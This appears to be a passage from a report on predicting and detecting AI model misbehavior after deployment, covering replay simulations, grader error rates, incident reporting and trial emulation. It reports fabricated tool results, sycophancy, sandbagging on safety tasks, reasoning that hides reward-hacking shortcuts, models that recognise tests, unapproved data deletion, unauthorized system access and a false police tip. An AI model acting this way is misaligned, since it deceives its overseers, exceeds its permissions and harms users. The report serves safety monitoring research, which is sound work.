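| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

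The simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected calculator hacking to fall to less than a sixth of that rate, but it tripled.

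Calculator hacking only partly explains the failed test. Without it, the simulation's average score would still have been slightly worse than the simple forecast's. The score measures how improbable the observed counts would be if a forecast were right, so misses on common behaviors weigh heavily. The forecast for fabricated facts worsened the average most. For GPT-5.4, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5 with either method, but the largest was 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the simple forecast.

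Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favors a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is a fair defense, since large changes matter most to a developer, but a developer only finds out after release which categories have changed. OpenAI concedes that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted increase is real or comes from the simulation.

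The researchers also revised the forecasts along the way.

| Version | When | p, against unchanged rates | p, against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | April 20, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made the April revision because they had found ways to make the simulation more realistic. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and they had miscalculated the estimates from the difficult prompts. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better, and the researchers published the less favorable results. They also decline to treat the 0.047 as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing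 the data.

A company deciding on a release would have had only the first forecasts, which did not clearly beat either alternative. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave a more favorable picture, reporting the 92 percent success rate on large changes without mentioning the failed test.

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has a better record, but only from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and found the behavior, so the company could have learned of it before the release by running the audit then. This was the only new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

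### An imperfect copy of the product

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's. To separate these two sources of error, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. This removes the difference in conversations, so any remaining gap between the forecast and the real rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

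Suppose a behavior occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies after release. Replaying the model on its own conversations gives a rate of 12, and replaying it on its predecessor's gives 10. The environment accounts for a 2.5-fold error (30 divided by 12) and the change in conversations for a 1.2-fold error (12 divided by 10), which multiply to a threefold total error.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including much of the calculator hacking error. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause is that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product, which the researchers say they have since fixed.

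This is encouraging, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But all four models were successive versions in one chat product, so their users probably changed little. The results might be quite different for a model that attracts new users or new kinds of work. The two errors can also partly cancel, in which case fixing only one would make the forecast worse.

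Rates varied a good deal from week to week even while a single model was in service, and in the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of it may occur because OpenAI updates the system prompt while a model is in use. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period for variety, but they now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

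### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, which can make it look safer than it is. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Replaying old conversations should reduce it, because the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2.

| | Real conversations | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
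|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The ordinary tests included mathematics questions, coding tasks, and scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception. Their format made them easy to spot, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

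The simulation's rates are slightly lower than the real ones, which seems odd for an artificial setting. A commenter on a forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that the gap exists because models suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

This comparison replayed conversations with GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.2 itself. In a real forecast, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and the candidate might detect that they don't sound like its own. A more capable candidate might be better at detecting the difference.

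### Replaying a coding agent

In a chat, the candidate model only has to write text. A coding agent also reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, and may do so hundreds of times in one session. The developer usually can't rebuild all those systems as they were during the original session. Nor can it safely connect an unreleased model to the live ones, because the model could cause real damage during the test.

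OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model runs a command, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. It can consult the original session, so it can return the same output if the candidate runs the same command. It also has a database of past commands and their results, and a copy of the code as it was at the time, where it can run commands that don't need a network. It can look things up on the network but can't change anything there.

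Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex. They gave a version of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had it judge which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation ran without the extra resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it ran with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its rates of misaligned behavior were also close to the real ones.

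These results are impressive for ordinary sessions. But the simulator's best resource is the original session, which is least useful when the candidate does something its predecessor didn't. If the old agent never deleted a folder, the simulator can run the deletion in its copy of the code, but it has to predict how other systems would react. The sessions also came only from traffic for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code, and agents may behave differently in the rest of the traffic.

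### Forecasts in published safety reports

OpenAI has since published such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT by replaying conversations with GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, while disallowed replies about mental health would fall by about 40 percent and false claims of completed work by about 30 percent. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

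The company compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that flaws affecting both would tend to cancel. It tested each category at the 10 percent significance level without correcting for the number of categories. Chance alone could therefore make up to one in ten unchanged categories appear to have changed.

OpenAI checked the simulation itself by replaying GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison impossible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. Developers that keep improving their methods will often have this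 problem. They could keep a copy of the old graders and software until they have checked the forecasts made with them.

The same report comes closest to a confirmed forecast for coding agents. Replays of employees' coding sessions predicted that Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an unfinished version of Sol, so this was an easier test than predicting a model's behavior from its predecessor's logs alone.

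In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the opposite trend. Of 54,218 replayed coding tasks, 34 led to a serious flag with Astra, compared with 73 with Sol, a reduction of 53 percent. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Minor flags also fell, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, though flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

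Astra looked better in some purpose-built tests than it did in the replay. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target beside very difficult hacking problems. Sol attacked the target in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. Someone who saw only that test might conclude that the problem had disappeared.

Evaluation awareness complicates the Astra result. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the suspicions in Astra's written reasoning don't fully explain the difference, but suspicions that don't appear there could still have affected its behavior.

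OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which the simulated session fooled the judge 42.6 percent of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test measures how well Sol can spot a simulation, and Astra may be better at it.

The graders also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. The news site Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, first author on the deployment simulation paper, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. If Astra was doing this, replays could miss some of the misbehavior they are meant to find, however realistic the setting.

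### Can outsiders do the same?

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time.

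Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but are hardly precise enough to decide whether a rate is acceptable. Replaying WildChat conversations did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations took place long before that model existed.

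Replaying old conversations worked much less well for agents' work. In the six categories most closely tied to that work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, given that two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the grader could no longer compare the model's answers with its reasoning.

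Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high or, as the researchers suggest, because Petri's overall scores depend mostly on everyday faults. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. The researchers checked the forecasts for their own company's models but couldn't do the same for other companies' models without those companies' private data.

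### Beyond the next reply

The simulation stops after one reply, which matters if a model's early mistakes lead to later ones. Suppose a candidate agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of turns until its first violation, and in 20 percent of turns after that. The old agent never broke any, so every prefix in the log shows good behavior, and replay gives a rate of 1 percent. In real sessions of ten turns, the candidate would break a rule in about 1.8 percent of turns, because a violation early in a session would make later ones more likely.

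In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This may hold for chats in which a user asks a few separate questions, but it is less clear for an agent that works alone for hours. A longer simulation would also need a simulated user, who may not react as a real one would.

Real users also change their habits. If a new model is better at coding, people will give it larger projects and check its work less closely, and the old log contains few prefixes like that. A developer could replay the hardest tasks in the log separately to see whether misbehavior increases with difficulty, but it would still have to guess how many such tasks users will bring.

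The simulation leaves out some conversations. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, among others, and the coding forecasts used only data from OpenAI employees. OpenAI describes the coding results as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers. It also doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

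New tools are the hardest case. If a new model is the first that can send email, a developer can add an email tool to old conversations and see whether the new model misuses it. But the people in those conversations were using a model that couldn't send email, so few of them asked it to.

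## Does the log record the harm, and can reports fill the gaps?

Every method described so far needs someone, usually a grader, to decide which logged sessions caused harm. When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can get the harm rate badly wrong.

### Small errors and rare harms

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, and a model gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000. The grader flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 0.1 percent of the 99,990 harmless replies, or about 100. That makes 108 flags per 100,000 replies, almost eleven times the true rate of harmful replies, and 93 percent of the flags are false alarms.

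About 99.9 percent of the same grader's flags would be right on a test in which half the replies were harmful. Developers have good reason to build such tests, since ordinary traffic contains few problems to test graders on. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested graders at OpenAI on conversations with more problems than usual and found that newer models such as GPT-5 graded more accurately than older ones such as o1. This is a sound way to rank graders, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use.

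If the analyst knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 108 − 100, or 8 per 100,000, and the denominator is 0.799, so the result is 10 per 100,000.

The correction subtracts one number from another of almost the same size, so a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. An analyst who assumed a specificity of 99.95 percent would get a rate of 73 per 100,000 from the same flags. Even if people checked 100,000 harmless replies by hand to measure the specificity, the standard error would be about 10 per 100,000, as large as the rate the analyst is trying to find.

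Having people read the 108 flagged replies takes less work. They would find the 8 harmful ones, and dividing 8 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.8 again gives a total of 10 harmful replies. This removes the false alarms, but the analyst still has to know the sensitivity, which depends on the 2 harmful replies among the 99,892 that the grader passed.

Developers comparing two models may hope that a grader's errors will cancel out. The next table lists an old model and three possible successors.

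| Model | True harms per 100,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per 100,000 | Rate after correction with the old model's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 80% | 99.9% | 108 | 10 |
| Twice as harmful, same grader errors | 20 | 80% | 99.9% | 116 | 20 |
| Equally harmful, fewer false alarms | 10 | 80% | 99.95% | 58 | −53 |
| Twice as harmful, harder to catch | 20 | 30% | 99.9% | 106 | 7 |

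When the grader makes the same errors on both models, doubling the harm raises the number of flags by only 7 percent, but the correction recovers the true rates. The correction fails when the errors differ. A successor whose style sets off fewer false alarms seems to do about half the harm, and the formula gives an impossible negative rate, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. The analyst would see no such sign with the model in the last row, which does twice as much harm as the old model but has a lower corrected rate.

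Error rates can easily differ when one language model grades another. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes having a model score professionals' exchanges with AI systems against written policies and evidence, and acknowledges that this is circular. Known biases of such graders include sycophancy and a preference for writing like their own. The proposed remedies include fixed scoring rules and reference documents. In a small trial, the grader gave the same scores on a second run, which is a useful check on consistency, but it could have missed the same harm both times.

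### Three harms that records missed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's tests on stored prompts had generally looked good, as had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It completed the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that it had a problem, and began to restore the old version on Monday.

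An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so confounding probably doesn't explain this failure. But the company compares the groups only on the outcomes it chooses to record. OpenAI recorded whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The company had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained this way may earn better ratings without being more helpful, which makes the ratings less useful as a test.

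Harm can also disappear from a record because the system stops mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well on a task without really doing it, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. In a similar run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same.

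If the shortcuts also increased by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A grader that caught only the ones the model mentioned would have counted 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the model would have appeared to improve. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, but the graders in OpenAI's deployment simulations also read models' reasoning and could lose sensitivity in the same way.

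The third harm sat in two sets of records for months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip landed in the website's spam, so no investigator wasted time on it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. The company judged that the cases it had found did little real damage.

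A developer who searches old logs for such events also needs to know how many the search would miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The search overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that misses one case in five would still find all four 41 percent of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find than others.

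### Reports of suspected harm

People who use a system, or who suffer from its mistakes, may notice harm that its log doesn't contain. Drug regulators have long relied on reports from such people. Monitoring medicines for harm, especially after approval, is called pharmacovigilance, and much of it depends on doctors, patients and manufacturers reporting when they suspect that a drug hurt someone, even if they can't prove it. Analysts search these reports for safety signals, which are patterns that justify an investigation but don't establish what caused the harm or how often it occurs.

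The same approach could work for AI. In the following invented example, users send complaints about a new coding model and about all the other models on the market.

| | Reports of lost data | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of reports that concern a particular harm. Lost data makes up 40 of 1,000 reports about the new model, or 4 percent, and 200 of 20,000 reports about the others, or 1 percent:

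proportional reporting ratio = (40 / 1,000) / (200 / 20,000) = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio divides the reports of lost data by the other reports, instead of by all reports:

reporting odds ratio = (40 / 960) / (200 / 19,800) = 4.1

The two ratios are close because lost data is a small share of all complaints. If it made up half of the reports about the new model and a quarter of the rest, the first ratio would be 2 and the second 3. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 4.0 runs from about 2.9 to 5.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Publicity or a difference in who uses the model still could.

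Neither formula uses the number of sessions. This helps regulators, who often don't know how many people take a drug, but it also means the ratios cannot give a rate of harm. Suppose the other models handled 100 million sessions and drew 2 reports of lost data per million. If the new model handled 1 million sessions, it drew 40 reports per million, which is 20 times as many. If it handled 50 million, it drew 0.8 per million, less than half as many. The proportional reporting ratio is 4.0 in both cases. Even the number of reports per session would not give the rate of harm, because 40 reports could come from 40 losses or from 4,000.

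The ratio can also rise because a system has improved. If the developer fixed the faults behind half of the other complaints about the new model, 480 of those complaints would remain. Lost data would then make up 40 of 520 reports, and the ratio would rise to 7.7 even though no more data had been lost.

### Luck, masking and publicity

An analyst who compares hundreds of systems on hundreds of harms will find some large ratios by chance, especially where the counts are tiny. If the analyst expects 0.1 reports of some harm, based on the other models' reports, a single report gives a ratio of 10. Bayesian shrinkage reduces this problem by starting from the assumption that ratios are probably near 1 and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. In one common version, the analyst adds one half to both the observed and the expected number of reports. This lowers the single report's ratio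 from 10 to 2.5 (1.5 divided by 0.6), but the ratio for the 40 reports of lost data, against an expected 10, falls only from 4.0 to 3.9.

Shrinkage helps an analyst decide what to look at first in a long list, but it is a poor reason to ignore a single report that an agent has deleted a hospital's records. Someone should read and check that report.

Masking occurs when one notorious product supplies so many reports of a harm that other products look normal beside it. Suppose lost data makes up 10 of 1,000 reports about another new model, or 1 percent. The share is the same for the rest of the market, so the ratio is 1.0 and nobody investigates. But a single badly designed agent might account for 150 of the market's 200 reports of lost data and 2,000 of its 20,000 reports overall. Without that agent, the market's share is 50 of 18,000, or 0.28 percent, and the model's ratio is 3.6. Analysts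 can check for masking by leaving out the most-reported products and recalculating the ratios.

Publicity changes how readily people report. If a newspaper writes about data lost to the new model, and the model's users become four times as likely to report such losses, the 40 reports become 160, out of a new total of 1,120. The ratio rises from 4.0 to 14.3, although the model is no more dangerous. Even if all the reports are true and the article was right, the analyst can no longer treat the rise as independent evidence for the article's claim.

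### Testing as the reports arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and an analyst wants to act as soon as there are enough of them. But an analyst who runs an ordinary 5 percent test 50 times as the data accumulate, and stops at the first positive result, will raise a false alarm about a third of the time even if nothing is wrong. Sequential tests use a stricter threshold, chosen to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5 percent.

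Vaccine researchers use such tests to monitor new vaccines. The American Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the records of several large health care organizations, so its analysts know how many people received a vaccine and can calculate how many cases of an illness to expect without any effect of the vaccine. A simple sequential test compares two explanations, that the vaccine does nothing and that it doubles the risk. With O observed cases and E expected ones, the data are this many times as likely if the risk has doubled:

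likelihood ratio = 2^O × e^(−E)

The analyst updates the ratio as cases come in and raises an alarm if it ever reaches 20. If the vaccine does nothing, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. For example, with 4 expected cases, 10 observed cases give a ratio of 18.8, just below the threshold, and an eleventh raises it to 37.5. The Datalink's analysts have used a version that doesn't require them to specify the size of the increase in advance.

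An AI company could monitor its own systems this way, because it knows how many sessions they handle. Outsiders often have only the reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts sequential testing to that situation. The method looks for groups that make up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. The analyst has to know each group's share of the users, but not how much its members use the system or how many of them it has harmed.

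Suppose people who work on live databases are 20 percent of a coding agent's users but send 35 percent of the reports. They are overrepresented by a factor β of 1.75. Let b be the largest factor by which their reports per harm could exceed the average. Dai and colleagues prove that the group's risk is then at least β/b times the average, which is 1.4 times if b is 1.25. But people with live databases have more to lose and may report harm more readily. If b could be 1.75, the reports provide no evidence that these users are at higher risk. The analyst can't learn b from the reports alone.

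With other assumptions, the method can also give a rate of harm. Suppose group members who have suffered harm report at twice the whole population's average rate, and the other members report at the average rate. If the group is overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 1.5, at least half of its members must have suffered harm. This result depends heavily on the assumed reporting rates.

The researchers tried the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. In both cases it found groups that earlier work had shown to suffer more harm, and it needed only a fraction of the data used before. This is good evidence that the method can be fast, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on new systems, where nobody knows in advance which groups suffer more harm and the reporting habits of different groups may be unfamiliar.

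The method also misses harm that an update causes equally across all groups, because no group stands out. GPT-4o's sycophancy may have been close to this. Dai, Raji and colleagues note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that it appeared to affect users of all kinds. Comparing total complaints with the usual number would have had a better chance of catching it.

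### Incident databases for AI

AI already has public collections of incidents, but they mostly contain news stories. The AI Incident Database, for example, had about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of such incidents combines three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

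The researchers suggest estimating trends in harm and in use separately. If harm triples while use doubles, harm per use has risen by half. This works even if the database contains only a small fraction of all harms, as long as that fraction stays about the same. They then sort problems into four categories by whether use and harm per use are rising or falling. A problem is "escalating", for instance, if harm per use is rising and use is not shrinking. They don't classify a problem when the data are too poor.

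Their own example shows how unstable the reported share can be. They looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases. For 2025 it had 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all the increase must come from the other three, which combined many cases. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase therefore reflects what companies and professional bodies disclosed at least as much as any change in what chatbots did.

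Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from infectious disease surveillance. They divide a harm's history into six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare cases and working controls. To place a harm in a phase, analysts adjust incident counts for levels of use, media attention and late reports. For example, if only 30 percent of incidents usually reach the database within a month, 6 incidents so far this month suggest an eventual total of about 20.

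The researchers tested this on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars drive. The AI Incident Database contained 75 self-driving car incidents over 128 months. It had none for 57 percent of those months, and reports came an average of 170 days after the incident. After comparing the database with California's records, the researchers concluded that statistical models could not determine the phase alone and that experts should do it with the models' help. For deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), they had no count of use, so they substituted the number of programmers who had bookmarked popular deepfake software, a very rough guide to how many people make deepfakes.

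Mandatory reporting would help, but current laws require little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving some systems, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law covers only the most serious incidents and a few leading developers.

### Collecting better reports and better logs

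Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an organization that combines the reports. The organization decides in advance what pattern would lead it to act. It could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an independent body. The proposal is modeled on the American reporting system for vaccines, where an unusual number of reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination could lead to further research. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

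Social media partly fills the gap. Complaints about GPT-4o spread online within days, and some described the model encouraging people to stop taking their medication. But a complaint spreads most easily when it is funny or shocking and many people can recognize the problem. A fault that affects only a few people, such as an AI note-taker confusing the dosing schedules of certain drugs, might never attract attention online.

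Better logs can reveal faults that no user would report. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record for hospitals called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields:

- a header with times and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- internal artifacts, such as the model's reasoning
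- the outputs
- the outcomes
- the user's feedback

The software can add outcomes days later, with a note on how strongly each is linked to the model's output. Outcomes are often the hardest field to fill because the information may arrive late or be stored in another system.

The researchers tried MedLog in four hospital systems in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, in pilots ranging from 15 patients to about 790,000. In Bern, MedLog recorded the work of BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate for patients who later got worse and those who remained stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

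The records also showed a more worrying fault. BEACON's risk estimate fell the longer a patient went without a laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff had not been able to see this fault, because a missing alarm is much harder to notice than a false one. Noori and colleagues could find the missing warnings because the log connected each prediction to what later happened to the patient.

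A chat log rarely contains such outcomes, but users' replies can hint at them. Sheahan describes how OpenAI used models to search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the code deleted entire rows. This was clear only from the user's angry reply that everything was gone. A grader that read only the request and the code might well have missed the mistake.

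Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models, so it makes sense to check them for violations, but other conversations need checking too. If one conversation in ten had a worsening mood, and those broke the rules twice as often as the others, they would contain only 18 percent of the violations. Searching for worsening moods is also likely to miss harms that please people at the time, such as flattery.

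### Signals and silence

A signal can justify restricting a system, or at least investigating it, before anyone knows the rate of harm. OpenAI didn't need to know how many people the GPT-4o update had harmed before withdrawing it. It still had the previous version, so users would have lost little if the alarm had been false. A hospital would lose more by switching off a useful warning system because of a burst of publicity. It might do better to search its records first, or to restrict only the suspect part, as the hospital in Bern did with the first hour's alarms.

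The absence of reports is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent destroys data in 100 sessions and each affected user has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 37 percent, so silence is only 2.7 times as likely with a harmless agent as with this one. If each user had a 50 percent chance of reporting, silence after 100 losses would be almost impossible. A company therefore can't treat a lack of reports as reassuring unless it knows from other evidence how often affected users report harm.

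A developer can partly measure how much harm its log misses by planting known harms in sessions and counting how many its graders and reviewers find. Anthropic's study with paid testers did something similar for human approval. The testers refused fewer than one in seven of the planted commands, so a log of their refusals would have missed the rest. But planting works only for harms that someone has thought of, and OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

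## How often do conclusions from records match randomized trials?

We can test how far to trust records by using them to answer a question that a randomized trial has also answered, then comparing the results. Epidemiologists have made more than a hundred such comparisons for emulated trials.

A project called RCT-DUPLICATE systematically compared database studies of drugs with randomized trials. According to its website, as quoted by Duke University (2022), careful database studies should meet two conditions before being trusted where no trial exists. They should consistently match the results of published trials and predict the results of trials still running.

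### Thirty-two drug trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reported the project's results for 32 trials. The team had picked trials that seemed possible to emulate with American insurance claims. The claims had to record the treatments, the outcome and the main confounders, and cover enough patients to give the emulation at least as much statistical power as the trial. The team was more careful than most researchers who emulate trials. For each trial, they registered a protocol before comparing outcomes. They then compared people who had just started one drug with people who had just started another, using propensity scores to balance more than 100 characteristics.

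The correlation between the trials' and emulations' results was 0.82, where 1 would mean the pairs lie on a straight line. It was 0.93 for the 16 emulations that most closely matched their trials' designs and 0.53 for the other 16. The table shows five of the pairs. A hazard ratio below 1 means fewer bad outcomes with the tested drug.

| Trial | Condition treated | Hazard ratio in the trial | In the records, unadjusted | In the records, adjusted |
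|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | 0.65 | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) |
| ONTARGET | High blood pressure | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) | 0.68 | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) |
| DAPA-CKD | Kidney disease | 0.61 (0.51–0.72) | 0.41 | 0.80 (0.52–1.26) |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) |

For the LEADER trial, the analysis of patient records came close to the trial's result. Before adjustment, the drug seemed to cut the rate of heart problems by 43 percent. After adjustment, the reduction was 18 percent, compared with 13 percent in the trial. The trial compared the drug with a placebo, which doctors don't prescribe in ordinary practice. The researchers therefore compared it with another drug that they expected to have no effect on heart problems.

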